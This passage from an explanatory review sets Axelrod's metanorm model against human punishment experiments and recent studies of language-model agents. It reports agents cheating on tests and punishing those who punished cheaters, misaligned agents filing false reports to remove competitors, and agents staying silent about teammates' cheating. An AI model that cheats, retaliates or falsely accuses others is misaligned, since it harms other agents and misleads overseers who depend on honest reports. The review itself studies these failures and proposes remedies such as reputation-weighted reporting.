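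Participants neither punished people who had failed to punish non-cooperators nor rewarded people who did punish them. But they did support the rewarding of cooperators, either by rewarding those who had done it or by punishing those who had not. This counts against Axelrod's guess about punishment, although something like the link he proposed appeared for rewards.

Asian Scientist's *Does Giving Rewards Solve Social Dilemmas?* explains that a model by Okada and colleagues assumes people who are willing to give incentives will also give "meta-incentives" to others who do so. In the model, linking rewards to meta-rewards worked better than a system of punishment. Kiyonari and Barclay's results make the model's assumption more plausible than Axelrod's, but do not show that the same individuals give both kinds of reward.

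Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *When do we punish people who don't?*, asked when people think others should or must punish. For example, a company might fire a manager for failing to discipline abusive employees. Using economic games played for money and descriptions of everyday situations, they found that participants punished bystanders who had not punished a wrongdoer. Participants were much less inclined to punish victims who had done the same, and sometimes did not punish them at all.

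In Axelrod's game, every defection hurts all the other players, so an observer who doesn't punish a defector is also a victim. Martin and colleagues' participants tended to excuse victims who didn't punish. Their results support a metanorm for uninvolved bystanders and people with a duty to act, but give less support to the universal metanorm that Axelrod simulated.

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) compared peer punishment, in which players punish one another directly, with pool punishment, in which they pay into a fund used to punish defectors. In the experiment's public goods game, each player decided how much to contribute to a project that benefited the whole group. With peer punishment alone, adding second-order punishment made no significant difference to cooperation or efficiency. When both forms were available, adding second-order punishment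 reduced defection and moved players from peer to pool punishment, but it also lowered efficiency.

A fund makes second-order free riders easier to spot, because anyone who does not pay into it can be identified even when no one defects. Under peer punishment, people reveal that they are unwilling to punish only when they see someone defect. The experiment therefore offers little support for Axelrod's metanorm among equals, but it suggests that a similar rule can help an institution that people pay for in advance.

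Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, observe that punishment raises contributions but often brings little or no net gain, because it is costly and sometimes falls on high contributors. Their experiment added higher-order punishment, which lets people punish others for their punishments. Prietula and Conway describe this as a way to limit such misdirected attacks. It does not by itself create a metanorm like Axelrod's, because people are punished for punishing the wrong person rather than for failing to punish a defector.

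### Approval and anger

Kiyonari and Barclay also tested the weaker possibility that people admire punishers but do not penalise non-punishers. Their participants did not approve of punishers more than non-punishers, even when the non-punishers had clearly been unwilling to use either punishments or rewards to support cooperation.

A much larger survey suggests that approval depends on the kind of punishment. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021), Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues asked 22,863 people how appropriate they found various responses to norm violations. In every society, the less appropriate people found a violation, the more appropriate they found confrontation, ostracism and gossip. But countries that were less accepting of physical confrontation and ostracism tended to be more accepting of gossip.

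The first result fits part of Axelrod's guess, since worse violations make punishment seem more appropriate. But people can consider punishment appropriate without being angry at someone who doesn't punish. The second result suggests that a single number for vengefulness leaves out a lot, since someone who disapproves of confronting a wrongdoer may still be willing to gossip about them.

The two kinds of enforcement can move in opposite directions. Prietula and Conway cite 2002 work by Christine Horne and Anna Cutlip indicating that when punishing requires a greater sacrifice, people punish violations less, while metanorms can become stronger. If the two kinds of vengefulness were linked, a fall in one would always bring a fall in the other.

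## Experiments with AI agents

Axelrod's players were little more than pairs of numbers. Since 2024, researchers have run similar games with agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such an agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will do, so it may punish or hold back for reasons nobody programmed.

AI agents that belong to different companies and people now share the same online spaces. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, give the examples of marketing agents competing for attention on social media and personal agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. No single overseer controls all of these agents, and monitoring each one separately is hard at scale, so some designs rely on agents to police one another.

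*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying a bounty to an agent that flags suspicious behaviour, such as competitors taking turns to win bids, if an overseer confirms the report. If the bounty outweighs what an agent loses by reporting, nobody needs to punish agents for staying silent, though the scheme still needs an overseer to check the reports.

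Axelrod's metanorm has to work without rewarding agents for punishing. To test it, an experiment must make punishing lower the punisher's own payoff and let agents see who failed to punish a defector. Agents must also be free to punish that failure or ignore it, because punishment on instruction shows only that they can follow the rule.

### Cheaters who punished their critics

The earliest of these experiments took its payoffs from Axelrod. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 take a test worth about 50 points. An agent could cheat to gain about 30 more. The program then announced the scores and who had cheated, and the agents discussed the results in turn. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to deduct 90 from any other agent.

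These payoffs are ten times Axelrod's, but the game differs from his in two ways. Everyone learns about every act of cheating, so a bold agent no longer gambles on going unseen, and cheating does not reduce the others' payoffs. Each agent's prompt gave it scores out of 7 for boldness and vengefulness.

The behaviour Horiguchi and colleagues describe does not fit Axelrod's definition of a metanorm, although they use that definition and write in their abstract that the agents formed metanorms through conversation alone. They ran ten discussions among agents with high scores for both traits. In two of them, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. In two others, where almost everyone had cheated, agents punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that the punishers were disrupting order.

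This is close to the reverse of Axelrod's metanorm, which makes it risky to ignore a violation. Among these cheaters, responding to a violation was risky, and observers were safest saying nothing. The agents were enforcing an ordinary norm against punishing cheaters. They could also have punished silence, since the discussion was open to all, but the results include no case of this.

Horiguchi and colleagues also let the two traits evolve for 40 generations, during which the averages circled around middle values. This is little evidence of whether a norm would last, because the program replaced one of the group's fourteen trait values at random in each generation, which by itself pulls the averages towards the middle.

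### Moralists by instruction

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did have agents punish non-punishers, but wrote the behaviour into their prompts. Eight agents, in two groups of four, went out for meals and split the bill. An agent cooperated by ordering a budget meal and defected by ordering a premium one. Each agent started with one of four strategies:

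- Moralists cooperate and punish both defectors and non-punishers, as in Boyd and Richerson's model.
- Cooperator-punishers cooperate and punish defectors only.
- Easy-going cooperators never punish anyone.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.

After each meal, agents could switch to the strategy of a more successful agent. The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals, using two starting mixes of strategies and three settings for the penalty. When the prompts didn't specify the size of the penalty, reluctant cooperators took over from both starting mixes. When punishers lost 1 point and their targets lost 3 or 6, defection disappeared. Moralists then took over completely in two simulations and shared the population with cooperator-punishers in the other two.

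The underlying model, Llama 3, always ordered the meal its strategy called for, and it punished reliably. A formula determined how strategies spread. Each agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and copied the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other agent's lead in points. An agent 3 points behind would switch about 95 per cent of the time. An agent with an equal score would still switch half the time.

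Two of the simulations never settled because moralists and cooperator-punishers score the same once everyone orders the budget meal. Nobody is left to punish, so the mix of the two strategies changes by chance. In a population of eight that copies strategies this freely, either one could disappear within a few meals, and ten meals are too few to show whether moralists would last. The same kind of drift threatens the metanorm in Axelrod's game when metapunishment is a separate trait.

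### Distrust of silent bystanders

Agents can also leave those who fail to punish worse off without paying to do so. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had an agent running on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, watch someone refuse to share any of $10. The watcher had lost nothing but could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. Another agent, the chooser, then decided how much of its own money to entrust to the watcher. The researchers tripled that amount, and the watcher decided how much to return.

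Choosers who knew what the watcher had done sent an average of 50 per cent of their money to punishers and 41 per cent to non-punishers. Sending more to punishers was in their own interest, because punishers returned about 55 per cent of what they received and non-punishers about 45 per cent. Each dollar sent brought back roughly 1.65 dollars from a punisher and 1.35 from a non-punisher. This distrust of non-punishers avoids the regress of ever-higher punishments, because choosers are protecting their own money and need no further rule to make them do it.

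But the extra trust did not earn back the 2 dollars that the punishers had paid. They received more but also returned more, so on these averages both kinds of watcher kept about two-thirds of the chooser's original sum.

Watchers punished more often when they knew that choosers would learn of their decision (64.8 per cent) than when it stayed private (48.9 per cent). Reputation therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the punishment.

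These results depended on how Cross and colleagues built the agents. When the agents had no individual personalities, they all punished. Choosers ignored the watcher's record until another prompt told them to consider what kind of person they were dealing with. The researchers added such prompts until the agents reproduced the results of an earlier study with people, so the agents' distrust of non-punishers is weak evidence of what they would do unprompted.

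The choice of model can affect whether agents report cheating more than the threat of inspection does. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a cheating member and checked whether their final reports mentioned the cheating. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned it in 87 to 97 per cent of their reports, and the other models in 20 per cent at most. Overall, agents told to expect an auditor mentioned it in 31 per cent of reports, and the rest in 29 per cent. While selection within the group determines how vengeful players become in Axelrod's game, these agents seem to have had most of their readiness to report before they joined their teams.

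### False accusations

Axelrod's players punish only defections they have seen. Ye and Steinhardt studied what happens when agents can accuse the innocent. They built three simulated environments:

- Marketing agents write posts and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users.
- Chatbot services compete in pairs to give the answer that simulated users prefer.
- Fishing operators share a lake whose stock can collapse if they take too much.

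Each environment had written rules, and any agent could report another for breaking them. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing from then on. Half the agents were misaligned. Some of these had picked up bad behaviour from training on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the environments. Others had instructions to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

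The misaligned agents broke the rules more often, and many filed false reports against competitors. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as those misaligned through training. In the fishery, agents with the same training filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. A marketer gains when any competitor is removed, but a fisher gains most when those who overfish are removed.

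Axelrod's payoffs would have discouraged false accusations even if his rules had allowed them. A player who punished an innocent player would lose 2 points and take 9 from the victim, which would lower the average score of the nineteen other players by less than half a point. Selection would therefore work against false accusers. In Ye and Steinhardt's environments, agents lose nothing by making a report and can eliminate a rival with it. Penalizing agents for each report would deter some false accusations, but it would also give honest agents a reason to stay silent.

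The researchers tried several remedies. In one, a small language model checked every report before the system removed anyone. This protected more innocent agents, but an agent whose false report failed the check could file another. In a second version, the system removed anyone whose report failed the check, so an honest agent could be removed for one mistaken report.

The most dependable remedy gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting that falls faster with every false report:

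reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f × (f + 1) / 2)

Here v is the number of accurate reports an agent has filed, f is the number of false ones, and k sets the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent would need to file 6 accurate reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three.

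The system investigates an accused agent once the reputations of the agents who reported it add up to 2/3. A new agent can trigger an investigation alone, but a known false accuser can do so only if others also report the accused. Of the five methods, this one ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and misaligned agent. Removing false accusers worked better in several cases where agents were told to abuse the system, but in one case it did worse than removing agents at random.

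None of this tests a metanorm. Reporting was voluntary, and agents never learned who had reported whom, so nobody could punish an agent for failing to report. Failure to report was still a problem in early trials of the chatbot environment. Well-behaved agents missed obvious violations, so the researchers reminded every agent in its prompt to consider reporting.

A metanorm might increase both reporting and false accusations, because agents who can be punished for staying silent have a reason to report even when they are unsure. Accusations of silence are also harder to check than accusations of rule-breaking, because they depend on what the accused agent noticed.

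| Experiment | Cost of punishing | Could others see silence? | Response to non-punishers | Origin of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horiguchi and colleagues | 20 points | Yes | No punishment described | Agents' choices, with traits set by prompts |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | 1 point in four of six simulations | Yes | Punishment by moralists | Strategies set by prompts |
| Cross and colleagues | 2 dollars | Only in the public version | Less trust | Agents' choices, with personalities set by prompts |
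| Ye and Steinhardt | None | No | None | Agents' choices, after training or instructions |

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether AI agents, left to decide for themselves, would give up some of their own payoff to punish a bystander who let a violation go unpunished.

### How groups of agents respond to punishment

Axelrod's metanorm also depends on punishment making people behave better, but among language-model agents it sometimes does the opposite. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment, which raises contributions to a common fund in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, even though the agents understood that they could punish and did so. If punishment increases defection, a metanorm that produces more punishment would increase it further.

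Some groups of AI agents may also need punishment less than groups of people do. In public goods games, people usually start by contributing about half of what they have and then give less each round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran such a game with models of six sizes from the Qwen 2.5 family, and their contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. However, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found free riding among models built to reason step by step, in a game where agents could join a group whose members paid 1 token to take 3 from someone else.

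Agents that design their own rules seem to prefer a central authority. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to administer. People similarly prefer to pay into a punishment fund rather than punish one another directly, although these agents did not have to pay for their overseer.

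However, models overpredict punishment when asked how people behave. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 871 people on 450 everyday violations. It uses "metanorm" more broadly than Axelrod, for any shared expectation about how people respond when someone breaks a norm. Participants chose "do nothing" as the response 60 per cent of the time for strangers and 22 per cent for family and close friends. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than participants did, and the mismatch grew with social distance. An agent that relied on such predictions could overestimate the risk of breaking a norm, or wrongly assume that someone else would deal with a violation.

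In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested a shared resource, could punish others at some loss to themselves, and voted on a rule for the group. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from successful members lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with about 21 overall. Groups of initially selfish agents lasted about 38 rounds when they voted but did not learn from one another. Learning from successful peers can spread overharvesting, because the agents that take the most look successful until the resource runs out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version of Axelrod's game, copying the top scorer similarly undermined the norm by spreading leniency.

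### Recognising and learning a norm

A group of agents may cooperate without having a norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out that the same level of cooperation could come from shared expectations, imitation or a calculation that contributing brings better treatment. They tried to address this problem by asking agents what they expected. Philosophers could make a similar objection to Axelrod's behavioural definition of a norm.

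Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, each contributing up to 10 tokens per round to a common fund. After each round, they privately reported what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute. Agreement grew on both questions but remained stronger on what was typical. Asking the questions also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens in all four models tested, because the agents' answers became part of later prompts. The answers are text produced on request and may not reveal what drives an agent's decisions.

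These agents enforced cooperation through ratings, which influenced who played with whom in later rounds. Low contributors received worse ratings and had weaker ties to other agents, but hardly raised their contributions. Group discussion had a much larger effect. Rating others did not reduce an agent's payoff. Agents were rated only on their contributions, so lenient raters faced no penalty.

Punishment can also fail because agents do not understand what it is for. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, that has an arbitrary, unstated rule. The rule might forbid leaving by a certain door. Whenever anyone breaks it, a red X that everyone can see marks the offender. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and must then complete tasks without breaking it.

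Claude Opus 5, the most successful model tested, succeeded in 55.3 per cent of test episodes in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 per cent, but reached 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

The models' understanding of the rules improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all when they watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a mistaken idea of the rule while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted that idea, and revised it only after it was penalised itself. Further training raised a small model's success rate on unfamiliar rules from zero to 13.7 per cent at best, but did not noticeably improve its ability to learn from others.

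Axelrod's players don't face this difficulty because they have no rule to work out. Selection also spreads the effect of each punishment by making the strategies of punished players rarer. Agents that learn mainly from their own penalties would each need to be punished before they complied, which would mean much more work for the punishers. A metanorm would be even harder to learn, because agents would have to discover that failing to punish a violation is also an offence, and once a norm is in place there are few violations that they could fail to punish.
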